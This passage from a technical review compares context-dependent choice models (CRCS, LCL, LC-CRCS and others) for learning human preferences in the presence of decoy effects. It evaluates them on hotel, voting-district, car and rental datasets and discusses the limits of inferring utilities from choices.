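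Amortised methods can fail in another way when a model is wrong. Kühmichel and colleagues explain that a network that infers parameters from data may behave unpredictably when real data are unlike any of the simulations it was trained on. It may then fail to give even the answer that the wrong model implies. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) calls this a "silent failure" and gives the example of a network that confidently infers the parameters of a rare and extreme hurricane but underestimates the storm surge.

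CRCS is less exposed to this problem because its network takes only the options and the candidate parameters as inputs, not people's choices. A surprising choice just receives a low probability. The network still has to extrapolate when a question contains unfamiliar options or the search reaches parameters outside the training range, but designers can check for both in advance. However, the learner has to run a new search for each person or dataset, whereas a network that outputs parameters gives an answer at once.

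None of this helps if the theory leaves out something important about how people choose. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* concludes that no method fully solves the problem of a simulator with the wrong structure. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) proposes learning a correction for the difference between simulations and reality, but assumes the parameters keep their meaning despite that difference. For a reward learner, this would mean assuming that people have stable utility weights and that the theory is wrong only about how those weights lead to choices.

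## Models that learn context effects from data, and the combined model

CRCS starts from a theory of why decoys influence people, so it has only a few parameters to fit. Other researchers, without assuming a reason, kept the exponential formula of the Bradley-Terry model but let part of it depend on the choice set, and estimated that dependence from recorded choices. De Peuter and colleagues compared CRCS with two models of this kind, then combined it with one of them.

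### Comparing only the attributes that stand out

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people look only at the attributes on which the options differ most. For each choice set $C$, their model computes the variance of every attribute across the options and keeps the $t$ attributes with the largest variance. If $S(C)$ is this group of attributes, the probability of choosing option $x_i$ is

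$$p(y=x_i \mid C)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{k\in S(C)} w_k x_{i,k}\big)}{\sum_{j\in C}\exp\big(\sum_{k\in S(C)} w_k x_{j,k}\big)} .$$

The utility weights are the same in every question, and the person's true ranking uses all the attributes. If $t$ equals the number of attributes, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The idea fits data from a survey in which people judged which of two voting districts was more compact. For three of the districts, everyone chose the first over the second, 67% chose the second over the third, and only 70% chose the first over the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people should choose the first over the third at least as often as they choose it over the second, because the third is the weaker alternative. Bower and Balzano's model can explain the lower figure because different attributes may matter in each pair. They found that 17 of 48 such triples violated the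 Bradley-Terry prediction, though with about 55 judgements per pair, some of these violations will be due to chance.

The model does much worse with decoys. If the attributes of Huber and colleagues' beers are scaled so that the two original beers differ equally on price and quality, all three decoys for the cheaper beer (range, frequency and range-frequency) make quality vary more than price. With $t=1$, the model then predicts that people compare only quality and prefer the more expensive beer, so adding a decoy makes them less likely to choose its target. The frequency decoy has the same quality as the target, so the model also predicts that people choose the two equally often, but students rarely chose decoys. With two attributes, the only other setting is $t=2$, which is the Bradley-Terry model again.

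### Letting the choice set shift the weights

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let the weights themselves depend on the choice set. In their Linear Context Logit (LCL), the probability of a choice is

$$p(y=x_i \mid C)=\frac{\exp\big((w+M\bar x)^\top x_i\big)}{\sum_{j\in C}\exp\big((w+M\bar x)^\top x_j\big)},$$

where $\bar x$ lists the average of each attribute over the set. $M$ is a square matrix, and its entry $M_{pq}$ is the change in the weight of attribute $p$ when the average of attribute $q$ rises by one unit. If $M$ is zero, LCL is the Bradley-Terry model. In an example with restaurants, a higher average price raises the weight on the wine list and lowers the weight on quick service.

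This can produce a decoy effect, as the following example shows. Each hotel has an affordability and a rating, both measured relative to the average hotel, with higher numbers better. Hotel A is at (1, −1), hotel B is at (−1, 1), and the traveller has weights of (1, 1). $M$ has 0.4 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. When only A and B are on offer, affordability and rating both average zero, so the weights don't change and each hotel gets half the choices.

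Now add hotel D at (−1.5, 0), which is more expensive than B and has a lower rating. The averages become (−0.5, 0), so the weights become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Hotel | Utility, original weights | Share, Bradley-Terry | Utility, shifted weights | Share, LCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
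| A (1, −1) | 0 | 45% | −0.2 | 35% |
| B (−1, 1) | 0 | 45% | 0.2 | 52% |
| D (−1.5, 0) | −1.5 | 10% | −1.2 | 13% |

The decoy D makes the set more expensive on average, so price matters less, which helps the more expensive hotel B. B's share rises from 50% to 52% even though D is sometimes chosen, so LCL can violate regularity. LCL can also match Wedell's control. Adding a hotel at (−1.5, −1.5), which is worse than A and B on both attributes, lowers both weights to 0.8 and leaves A and B equally likely to be chosen.

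But the same matrix reverses the similarity effect. If the third hotel is a near-copy of B, the weights become about (0.87, 1.13) and A's share falls from 50% to 23%, whereas in experiments an option like A tends to keep most of its choices. With diagonal entries of −0.4, A keeps 46%, but hotel D then hurts B instead of helping it. Tomlinson and Benson note that positive diagonal entries fit the attraction effect and negative ones fit the similarity effect. For these two hotels, no single matrix can produce the similarity effect and also let each hotel gain from its own decoy, because the log odds between A and B change linearly with the third hotel's attributes.

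LCL can also reproduce only part of the compromise effect. Suppose three cameras are evenly spaced along a straight line from cheap and basic to expensive and good. Whatever the weights, the middle camera's utility is the average of the other two, so the exponential formula gives it at most a third of the choices. In Tversky and Simonson's experiment it got half of them. LCL can shift the odds from the cheap camera towards the middle one, but a change in weights that does this favours the most expensive camera even more. Bower and Balzano's model has the same limit. The limit depends on utility being a weighted sum, and a curved utility function could avoid it.

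LCL has practical advantages. It works with attributes, so it can predict choices among hotels nobody has seen before, and gradient descent reliably finds the best fit. It can also reveal effects nobody was looking for. For example, in booking data from the travel site Expedia, users who saw more hotels on sale were willing to pay more.

Tomlinson and Benson point out that such findings are correlations. They also found that people picked more expensive hotels when the options had more stars, but people who search for five-star hotels probably already care less about price before they see the list. The matrix would then record a difference between people as if it were an effect of the choice set. Showing people randomly chosen sets would remove this problem.

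The model also assumes that each weight has one baseline, from which every attribute's influence starts. In real data, Tomlinson and Benson found different baselines for different influences, so they built a second version that gives each attribute its own small model and mixes the results. This version is more flexible but, like CRCS, can have several local optima.

### Effects between particular options

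Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, go further and drop attributes altogether. In their context-dependent random utility model, each option $j$ raises or lowers the utility of each other option $i$ by its own amount $u_{ij}$:

$$p(y=i \mid C)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{j\in C,\, j\neq i}u_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{k\in C}\exp\big(\sum_{j\in C,\, j\neq k}u_{kj}\big)} .$$

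This model easily fits the example of the trips to Paris and London. The split between Paris and London changes from 70/30 to 60/40 if the London trip without coffee raises the utility of the other London trip by 0.44 more than it raises the utility of Paris. The model can reproduce all three classic effects in the same way. If only three options exist in total, it can fit any set of choice probabilities.

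This flexibility requires a lot of data, because the model has $n(n-1)-1$ free parameters for $n$ options, or 39,799 for 200 hotels. Seshadri and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by giving each option two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences other options and one for how they influence it. With two numbers per list, 200 hotels require 800 parameters. The model still can't predict anything about a 201st hotel, because it doesn't use price or ratings.

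They also proved that choices from sets of a single size can't determine the model's parameters, however many choices there are. All four of De Peuter and colleagues' datasets of human choices have this problem, because every question within a dataset offers the same number of options. A penalty on large parameter values selects one solution, but the estimates then partly reflect the penalty.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, bring attributes back and allow more complicated effects. They write the utility of option $i$ as a sum of terms that involve more and more of the other options:

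$$u_i(C)=v_i+\sum_{j}v_i(j)+\sum_{j<k}v_i(j,k)+\dots$$

The first term depends only on the option itself, the next terms give the effect of each other option, and the terms after those give the extra effect of each pair of other options. In their account, the attraction and similarity effects require only the terms for single options. The compromise effect requires a term for a pair, because an option is in the middle only if there is an extreme on each side.

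A neural network computes these terms layer by layer. It first turns each option's attributes into a list of numbers. The first layer averages these lists over the whole set, multiplies the average by a function of the option's own list, and adds the product to that list. Each option's list now contains the effects of single other options. The second layer averages the updated lists, which adds the joint effects of pairs of other options. If a researcher stops at two layers, the model contains no effects of larger groups. Earlier neural networks for choice mixed all these effects together.

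Zhang and colleagues used this control to study how complicated context effects are. On data on how people travel to shops in San Francisco, a network limited to the effects of two other options fitted almost as well as an unrestricted one (NLL per choice of 1.5339 against 1.5331). On Expedia bookings, DeepHalo predicted new choices better than the more flexible version of LCL (NLL of 2.526 against 2.560).

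Despite these successes, the model does not give a reward learner the stable utilities it needs. Zhang and colleagues explain that choices reveal only how other options change one option's utility relative to another's. Different values of $v_i$, the closest thing in the model to a stable utility, can therefore produce exactly the same choices. For example, the learner could predict which hotel people will book from a given list, but couldn't determine a unique value for a hotel apart from the list.

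### Adding the weight shift to CRCS

De Peuter and colleagues found that LCL sometimes predicted choices better than CRCS. They suspected that one attribute was changing how much people cared about another, which CRCS can't represent. In CRCS, a traveller uses the same weights in every question, so expensive hotels in the set can change what the traveller believes the other hotels are worth but can't make the traveller care more about ratings.

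Their combined model, LC-CRCS, uses LCL's formula to shift the weights and then gives the shifted weights to CRCS:

$$\hat q\big(y \mid x,\; w+M\bar x,\; \theta\big).$$

The learner can find $M$, $w$ and the noise parameters $\theta$ together by gradient descent, without retraining the neural network.

The traveller from the earlier example has a weight of −0.6 on price and 0.8 on rating, and chooses among hotels A (−1, 0), B (1, 1.5) and C (1.2, 1.2), with C as a decoy for B. If each unit of average price adds 0.2 to the weight on rating, the average price of 0.4 raises that weight to 0.88. B's utility then rises from 0.6 to 0.72, while A's stays at 0.6. CRCS adds the decoy's effect, which also favours B.

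B has now gained for two reasons, and a learner given only the choices may not be able to tell them apart. It could attribute B's popularity to the comparisons, to the matrix or to a higher underlying weight on ratings. Suitable questions would help, such as one that adds an expensive third hotel with an excellent rating, which raises the average price without being dominated by B.

De Peuter and colleagues trained the network only on weight vectors of length 1, but the shifted vector in this example has a length of 1.07, and a large shift could change the length much more. Unless the learner rescales the vector, the network has to extrapolate. A longer vector also increases the differences between utilities while the calculation noise stays the same, so the shift can change how consistent the traveller seems as well as what they prefer.

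The free matrix also makes the utility weights harder to interpret, because choices can't show whether a shift in the weights is a distortion or a real change in what the person wants. Someone may reasonably care more about the wine list at an expensive restaurant, for example, and a system acting for them should remove that shift only if it is a distortion.

$w$ describes the person's weights when every attribute averages zero across the choice set, so its meaning depends on where the analyst puts zero. Moving the zero point of the attributes by $c$ changes $w$ to $w+Mc$, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model with a linear utility function this has no effect. De Peuter and colleagues measure attributes from their average, so $w$ applies to a typical choice set. However, if the effect of context on the weights is a distortion, there is no particular reason to think that typical sets are free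 of it.

### Learning the rules that people use

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, by Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), takes a route between a fixed theory and free fitting. They assume that a person first simplifies each attribute and then combines the results, but they learn the simplifications from each person's choices. Someone might, for instance, care only whether a patient has any dependents, and not how many. For two options $x_1$ and $x_2$, the probability of choosing the first is

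$$p(y=x_1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k}\big[h_k(x_{1,k})-h_k(x_{2,k})\big]\Big),$$

where $h_k$ is the learned rule for attribute $k$ and $\sigma$ is a fixed S-shaped function that turns the total into a probability.

This form follows from general conditions on choice. The order in which the options are presented must not matter. Given three options, the choice probabilities for the first and second and for the second and third must determine the choice probability for the first and third. The effects of changing two attributes must also combine predictably. A weaker version of this last condition lets one attribute determine the rule for another.

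Cousins and colleagues tested the model on two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. For one participant, whether a patient had any dependents mattered a lot, but a second dependent added little. The years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A standard linear model showed which attributes were important to this participant but missed these rules.

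The model predicted choices correctly about 90% of the time in both studies, about as well as the linear model. Its advantage is that people can read and check its rules. Good predictions don't prove that participants reason this way, but the method did recover known rules from simulated decision-makers.

Despite its psychological motivation, this model has no context effects. With the usual choice of $\sigma$, it is a Bradley-Terry model whose utility function is a sum of learned curves. Cousins and colleagues extend it to larger choice sets by assuming the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which rules out any influence from decoys. The model also can't explain the three voting districts, because its hidden utilities put every option on a single scale.

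Its flexible utility function nevertheless matters for the other models, because a curved utility function can look like a context effect. When a set has only two options and the matrix $M$ is symmetric, LCL's log odds are

$$(w+M\bar x)^\top(x_1-x_2)=f(x_1)-f(x_2), \qquad f(x)=w^\top x+\tfrac12\,x^\top M x .$$

This is exactly a Bradley-Terry model with the curved utility function $f$. If LCL beats a linear Bradley-Terry model on pairs, as in the districts data, the reason may simply be that people value attributes non-linearly. Only the asymmetric part of $M$ can show a context effect in pairs.

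### How much structure to build in

The models differ greatly in how many parameters they fit. The table gives the count for each model on the voting districts, which have six attributes.

| Model | What the choice set can change | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Nothing | 6 |
| Bower and Balzano | Which attributes count | 6, plus $t$ |
| CRCS | The person's estimate of each option's utility | 14 |
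| LCL | The weights | 42 |
| LC-CRCS | The weights and the estimates | 50 |
| Context-dependent random utility model, all 21,778 districts | Each district's utility, by a separate amount for each rival | About 474 million |

Before it is fitted to any human choices, CRCS can predict that adding a dominated hotel makes people more likely to choose the hotel that dominates it. LCL has to learn this effect from data, and the number of entries in its matrix grows with the square of the number of attributes. For the alternative-fuel cars, which have 21 attributes, LCL fits 462 parameters to 4,654 choices, and Tomlinson and Benson found that those choices don't determine all of the parameters. Built-in structure is therefore most useful when a system can ask each person only a few questions.

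However, more data can't correct a theory that leaves out a real effect. CRCS, for example, gives no reason to expect that sale tags make people willing to pay more. With enough choices, LCL can find such an effect even if no one has proposed it, as long as the effect is roughly linear.

LC-CRCS tries to get both benefits. De Peuter and colleagues gave each entry of $M$ a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, so the model starts from CRCS's predictions and departs from them to fit the data. The prior's standard deviation is 1, as large as the length of the whole weight vector, which is loose enough for a change in the choice set to reverse what a person seems to care about.

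## Predicting recorded human choices

De Peuter and colleagues fitted five choice models to some of the choices people made in earlier studies, then tested how well each model predicted the rest. LC-CRCS, the combined model, had the best score on three of the four datasets, tying with CRCS on one of them. LCL had the best score on the fourth. The improvements over the Bradley-Terry model are small, and on two datasets they may have little to do with decoys.

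### The four datasets

Ronayne and Brown (2016) collected the Hotels data online for *Multi-Attribute Decision by Sampling*. They recorded the prices and average ratings of the 200 cheapest Manhattan hotels on a booking site and wrote six questions, two for each of the three classic context effects. Both attraction questions offered a \$125 hotel rated 3.6 and a \$249 hotel rated 4.4. The third hotel was a decoy for the cheaper one (\$159, rated 3.3) in one question and a decoy for the more expensive one (\$278, rated 4.1) in the other. Each participant made one hypothetical choice. The totals that De Peuter and colleagues report imply about 607 choices, which matches the size of the group that chose without looking at other hotels first.

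Among people who said they weighed price and rating equally, the expensive hotel's share was 34 percentage points higher with its own decoy than with its rival's. The compromise effect was 38 points by the same measure, and there was no reliable similarity effect. Ronayne and Brown assigned the questions at random, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain such large shifts.

The weakness of Hotels is that it has only six questions, all of which appear in both the training and the test data, so the models never have to predict choices among unfamiliar hotels. A table of each hotel's share of the choices in each question would need only twelve numbers. It would have been a useful benchmark because it would show roughly how well any model could do.

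The District-Smart data come from research on the shapes of voting districts. Many US state constitutions require compact districts, to deter politicians from drawing boundaries that favour their own party, but the law barely defines "compact". Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2021), in *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness*, proposed that compactness has several dimensions but that people share a common understanding of it. In each of the dataset's 5,376 choices, someone judged which of two districts was more compact. The dataset describes the districts by six measures of shape, such as symmetry. A district's "utility" is how compact it looks to people, whether or not they like it.

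In the Car-Alt dataset, people chose among six hypothetical vehicles, some of which ran on electricity or natural gas. The vehicles have 21 attributes, including price, range, running costs and body type. The dataset contains 4,654 of the choices made in a survey of 4,747 urban households in California. *A Transactions Choice Model for Forecasting Demand for Alternative-Fuel Vehicles* is based on the same survey.

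The rental data of Dumbalska and colleagues are the only ones with many choices per person. Participants ranked three properties at a time by value, defined as the difference between the rent and what they had earlier said the property was worth. De Peuter and colleagues treated the top-ranked property as the choice. With hundreds of responses from each participant, they could fit every model separately to each person. The instructions fixed how people should trade worth against rent, so this is mainly a test of how well the models handle noise and context.

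### Scoring the predictions

The score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For each choice, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person took, and the total for $m$ choices is

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \ln p\big(y^{(l)} \mid x^{(l)}\big).$$

A lower total is better. Giving the recorded choice a probability of 1 adds nothing to the total, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the total a lot.

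Suppose a model gives probabilities of 60%, 50% and 20% to the options that three people choose. The three values are 0.51, 0.69 and 1.61, which average 0.94. Taking $e^{-0.94}$ turns this back into a typical probability of 39%. (This is a geometric mean, so it is a little lower than the ordinary average of 43%.)

Even a perfect model can't reach zero average log loss when people choose inconsistently. If 60% of people choose one option and 40% choose the other, the lowest possible average is 0.673, only slightly below the 0.693 of a model that gives each option a 50% probability.

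A model with more parameters can usually fit recorded choices better, even if it doesn't predict new ones better. De Peuter and colleagues therefore used cross-validation. They split the choices into equal parts called folds, fitted each model to all but one fold, and scored it on the remaining fold. They repeated this until every fold had been tested once. They used 50 folds of about 12 choices each for hotels, 20 folds for cars and 10 for voting districts. For the rental data, they cross-validated within each participant.

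De Peuter and colleagues used a Wilcoxon test to check whether one model beat another by more than luck. The test takes the difference between two models' scores on each fold, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same model. Comparing the models fold by fold matters because some folds contain harder choices than others. On Hotels, the standard deviation of a model's average score across folds was more than 0.1, larger than any difference between the models. With ten folds, a two-sided p-value below 0.01 requires a model to score better on at least eight of them. For the rental data, they compared the models participant by participant instead.

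### The results

The table gives the total NLL on the test choices, with the average per choice in brackets.

| Model | Hotels | Voting districts | Cars | Rental properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | (1.099) | (0.693) | (1.792) | (1.099) |
| Bradley-Terry | 573 (0.944) | 3,432 (0.638) | 7,414 (1.593) | 103,669 (0.629) |
| Bower and Balzano | 573 (0.944) | 3,432 (0.637) | 7,416 (1.593) | 103,711 (0.629) |
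| LCL | 553 (0.910) | 3,305 (0.614) | 7,290 (1.563) | 100,683 (0.613) |
| CRCS | 536 (0.882) | 3,371 (0.627) | 7,322 (1.573) | 100,450 (0.612) |
| LC-CRCS | 536 (0.882) | 3,276 (0.610) | 7,345 (1.591) | 99,147 (0.605) |

On hotels, voting districts and rental properties, LC-CRCS was significantly better than LCL, the Bradley-Terry model, and Bower and Balzano's model. On cars, LCL was significantly better than every model except CRCS. The published total for LC-CRCS on cars is 7,345 over 4,654 choices, which works out to 1.578 per choice, but the published per-choice figure is 1.591. By either figure, LC-CRCS did worse on cars than CRCS alone.

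Bower and Balzano's model scored almost the same as the Bradley-Terry model on every dataset. This is unsurprising for the hotel and rental property data, which have too few attributes for the two models to differ much.

Converted into typical probabilities of the option that people chose, the averages look like this:

| Dataset | Guessing | Bradley-Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
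| Hotels | 33.3% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Voting districts | 50.0% | 52.8% | 54.1% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Cars | 16.7% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Rental properties | 33.3% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 54.6% |

### How much a small gain can matter

On Hotels, replacing the Bradley-Terry model with CRCS raises the typical probability from about 39% to 41%. This is a modest improvement for a booking site that only wants to forecast sales, given that CRCS requires two hours of network training and makes the best fit harder to find.

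However, models with similar NLL can infer very different utilities, which matters when the goal is to learn what people value. In the Paris and London example, a Bradley-Terry learner that pooled the questions with and without the decoy misestimated the utility gap implied by each question by more than 0.2, but this error added only about 0.0055 per choice to the NLL.

The best model on each dataset improved on the Bradley-Terry model by between 0.024 and 0.062 per choice, several times the improvement in this example. The loss from ignoring a decoy grows roughly with the square of the shift it causes. Ronayne and Brown's attraction and compromise effects were more than three times as large as the ten-point shift in the example, so the loss from ignoring them should be at least 0.05 per choice, close to the difference on Hotels. A gain of this size is consistent with a meaningful correction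 to the utilities, but it can't show that the correction is right.

In the rental data, the standard deviation of average NLL across participants was about 0.26, roughly ten times the gap between the best and worst models. LC-CRCS had a total NLL 4,522 lower than Bradley-Terry. LCL achieved 66% of that reduction and CRCS 71%, so the two probably capture many of the same patterns. With hundreds of choices per person, the theory behind CRCS seems to offer little advantage over the matrix that LCL learns from scratch.

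### Voting districts: a gain without a decoy

A question about two districts has no third option that could act as a decoy. CRCS still predicted these choices better than the Bradley-Terry model, and LCL and LC-CRCS predicted them better than CRCS, so something other than a decoy effect must explain the improvement.

The attribute comparisons in CRCS can influence a choice between two options. Suppose two districts have the same utility, but the first is slightly better on five of six measures and much worse on the sixth. The Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split. In CRCS, a person's noisy calculations favour neither district on average, but five of the comparisons favour the first. If the measures have similar weights, CRCS predicts that the person will choose the first district more often than not. People may well judge shapes this way, though De Peuter and colleagues did not test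 whether such pairs account for the gain.

LCL has no comparisons of this kind, yet it did better than CRCS. Its gain could come from imitating a curved utility function, which it can do when there are only two options. All five models used weighted sums. Adding squares and products of the six measures to the Bradley-Terry model would be an easy way to test this explanation.

Missing attributes may matter too. Tomlinson and Benson had earlier fitted several models to the same judgements and counted how often each predicted the wrong district on test data. With the six measures, the Bradley-Terry model was wrong 40.1% of the time and LCL 37.6%. With 27 measures of shape, the Bradley-Terry model's error rate fell to 36.8%. Adding information about the districts helped about as much as letting the weights shift.

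A model that lets tastes vary between people had an even lower error rate. Tomlinson and Benson combined six Bradley-Terry models, each with its own weights, as if there were six types of person. With only the six measures, this mixture was wrong 32.7% of the time, although it includes no context effects within individuals. The test set had about 1,075 choices, so each error rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the mixture's lead over LCL is probably not due to chance. However, LCL had the lower NLL (3,278 against 3,351) when Tomlinson and Benson fitted both models to the whole dataset.

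De Peuter and colleagues also suspect that participants had different ideas of compactness, since the instructions encouraged them to use their own judgement. If so, part of the gain from LCL and LC-CRCS may come from treating differences between people as shifts in one person's weights. The comparison did not include a mixture model, so it can't show how much of the gain would remain once a model allows for different tastes.

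### Cars: when the questions depend on the person

When Tomlinson and Benson fitted LCL to the car data, some of the strongest effects looked odd: the more trucks a set contained, the more people seemed to like trucks, and the same was true of vans and station wagons. They traced this pattern to the survey's design. *A personal vehicle transactions choice model for use in forecasting demand* describes questions customised to each household, and Tomlinson and Benson found that the cars offered were similar in body type and price to the household's next planned purchase, so people who already wanted a truck saw more trucks.

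*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) explains how this can make a context effect appear where there is none. In its example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25% of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose the dog 75% of the time. Nobody wants a fish, and adding one changes nobody's choice. But cat people see only a cat and a dog three quarters of the time, and all three pets the rest of the time. Dog people see all three pets three quarters of the time, and only a cat and a dog the rest of the time.

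Among people who see only a cat and a dog, half are cat people and 50% choose the dog. Among people who also see a fish, 90% are dog people and 70% choose the dog. Adding a fish appears to make dogs more popular, which would violate regularity. If everyone saw both sets equally often, the share choosing the dog would be 62.5% with or without the fish.

Cross-validation doesn't catch this mistake, because the test choices come from the same survey as the training choices. A model that learned the false fish effect would predict the test choices better than a model that didn't. Its predictions would fail only when the choice sets were selected differently, as happens when a reward learner selects its own queries. Tomlinson and colleagues also proved that if the sets people see depend on their tastes, a group can produce any pattern of choice probabilities even when each person satisfies the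 independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Tomlinson and colleagues found signs that differences between travellers can look like context effects in two San Francisco travel datasets that researchers often use to study these effects. One contains the shopping trips on which Zhang and colleagues tested their neural network. A model with context effects fitted the data significantly better than one without them, but the improvement was no longer significant after Tomlinson and colleagues added the travellers' characteristics to both models. In the Expedia hotel bookings, context effects remained significant after the same adjustment.

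LCL's success on cars may therefore come from the survey's design. Its gain over the Bradley-Terry model is also much smaller on new choices than on the choices it was fitted to. LCL's total NLL was 660 lower when Tomlinson and Benson fitted both models to the whole dataset, but 124 lower on the test choices of De Peuter and colleagues. The fitting procedures differed somewhat, but a model with 462 parameters fitted to fewer than 5,000 choices is likely to overfit.

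De Peuter and colleagues attribute the weak result of CRCS to a shortage of choice sets for training its network. LC-CRCS includes the same weight shift as LCL, so it should also have been able to exploit the survey's design, but it predicted worse than CRCS, which lacks the shift. This supports the idea that the network was poorly trained or that the search over more than 460 parameters ended in a bad local optimum.

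### How secure the rankings are

The fit of CRCS and LC-CRCS depends on where the search starts, so the results above use the best of up to 50 searches per fold. De Peuter and colleagues also ran 20 separate searches on one randomly selected test set from each dataset, which show how well an average search does.

On the Hotels test set, LC-CRCS averaged 0.902 (standard deviation 0.063), which is worse than the Bradley-Terry model's 0.890 and much worse than LCL's 0.831. CRCS did better, at 0.855. On cars, CRCS averaged 1.620 against the Bradley-Terry model's 1.575, and on rental properties both CRCS and LC-CRCS averaged slightly worse than the Bradley-Terry model. Results on one test set need not match the overall results, but anyone who fits these models with a single search could lose the whole advantage.

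The folds aren't independent either. With 50 folds, any two training sets share 48 of their 49 parts, or 98% of their choices. With ten folds, the overlap is 89%. The fitted parameters are therefore nearly the same each time, and an unusual sample of participants affects every fold. The p-values for hotels, districts and cars are good evidence about further choices from the same people or people very like them, but they understate how much the results could change if researchers repeated the study. The significance tests on the rental data are the most trustworthy because De Peuter and colleagues fitted each participant separately and then compared participants, which largely avoids this problem.

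### Models missing from the comparison

The comparison included no rival psychological theory, although Ronayne and Brown had collected the Hotels data to test one. In their model, people recall a few other hotels, and the hotels on offer influence which ones they recall. Each option scores a point for every hotel it beats on both price and rating, and the person picks the option with the most points. The model fitted best when it assumed that people recall four hotels.

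Ronayne and Brown asked participants to plot where they thought 20 other hotels in the market would lie, and used the plots to predict their choices. The predictions were right 62% of the time in the attraction questions, where guessing between the two undominated hotels would be right 50% of the time. They were right 42% of the time in the compromise questions and 30% in the similarity questions, compared with 33% for guessing in both. These success rates can't be compared directly with NLL, so we can't tell from them whether the model would predict choices better than CRCS.

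Results from a second group in their experiment show a limit of all five models. Before choosing, these participants rated ten hotels that were each worse than the expensive hotel on both attributes but worse than the cheap one on only one. This made the expensive hotel more popular. The attraction effect fell from 34 points to 7 when the decoy favored the cheap hotel, and rose to 65 when the decoy favored the expensive one. People facing the same three hotels chose differently because of hotels they had seen earlier. In the theory behind CRCS, expectations affect choices, but the trained network that CRCS and LC-CRCS share uses one fixed set of expectations about hotels, and the other three models use none.

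The comparison by De Peuter and colleagues also left out flexible neural networks. Zhang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on other data, including 81,086 journeys in London. Their network, DeepHalo, had an NLL of 0.643 per choice on the test data, against 0.698 for the more flexible version of LCL. A neural network without context effects scored 0.683, so on these journeys a more flexible utility function helped more than LCL's shifting weights. On Expedia bookings, the flexible version of LCL did better than the network without context effects, with 2.560 against 2.578. The context models of De Peuter and colleagues all combine weighted sums with context effects, so comparing them can't separate the improvement due to context effects from the improvement due to a more flexible utility function.

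Even if one of these models predicted the four datasets better than LC-CRCS, it wouldn't necessarily be better for reward learning. Ronayne and Brown explicitly give up the assumption of stable underlying preferences, and DeepHalo doesn't determine a unique value for each option.

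## Whether the inferred utility function is the right one

A choice model can predict people's choices well and still be wrong about what they value, because different utility functions can predict the same choices when paired with different assumptions about how people choose. In the Paris and London example, adding a London trip without coffee cut Paris's share of choices from 70% to 60%. One explanation is that Paris is worth 0.85 more than London and this decoy makes London look 0.44 better than it is. Another is that Paris is worth only 0.41 more, and people underrate London by 0.44 until a second London trip makes them think harder about it. Both explanations predict both splits exactly, so collecting more answers to the same two questions wouldn't show which is right.

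The difference matters when a system acts on the estimate. If the price of the Paris trip rises by an amount worth 0.6 units of utility, a booking system should still choose Paris under the first explanation but switch to London under the second.

### Every utility function fits some theory of the chooser

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states the problem in its most general form. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which represents everything that turns the person's wants into actions, including their biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so $p(R)=\pi$.

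An observer who knows a person's policy $\pi$ perfectly still has to split it into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. Any reward function will fit, because the planner may ignore the reward and output $\pi$. For example, someone who always books the cheapest hotel may want to save money and be good at it, want to waste money but always choose the option that wastes the least, or want nothing and act out of habit.

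An observer may be unable to tell a person's wants from their biases, however many situations the observer sees. In that case, whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. Some other ambiguities in reward learning disappear once an observer has seen an ideal decision-maker in enough different environments.

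Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour does not help identify the right one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also determines the policy, and a few extra lines turn it into a program for the person who acts out of habit, so that trivial explanation is about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the wants and the planning also takes only a few lines, so simplicity can't rule out the incompetent spendthrift either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is longer than the trivial ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

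Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on allowing every possible planner, whereas CRCS allows only one form of planner, with a few adjustable numbers. A CRCS chooser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so reversing the signs of the weights changes the predicted choices, which rules out the incompetent spendthrift. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of restriction a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as sensible behaviour that can't be learned from observation alone.

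They mention computational rationality as a possible source of such assumptions, but they expect it to be extremely difficult to apply in practice and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection hardly applies to CRCS, which doesn't depend on where goals come from. It estimates each person's weights from choices and assumes only that people make good use of noisy perceptions in pursuing whatever they want.

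### When the assumed choice model is slightly wrong

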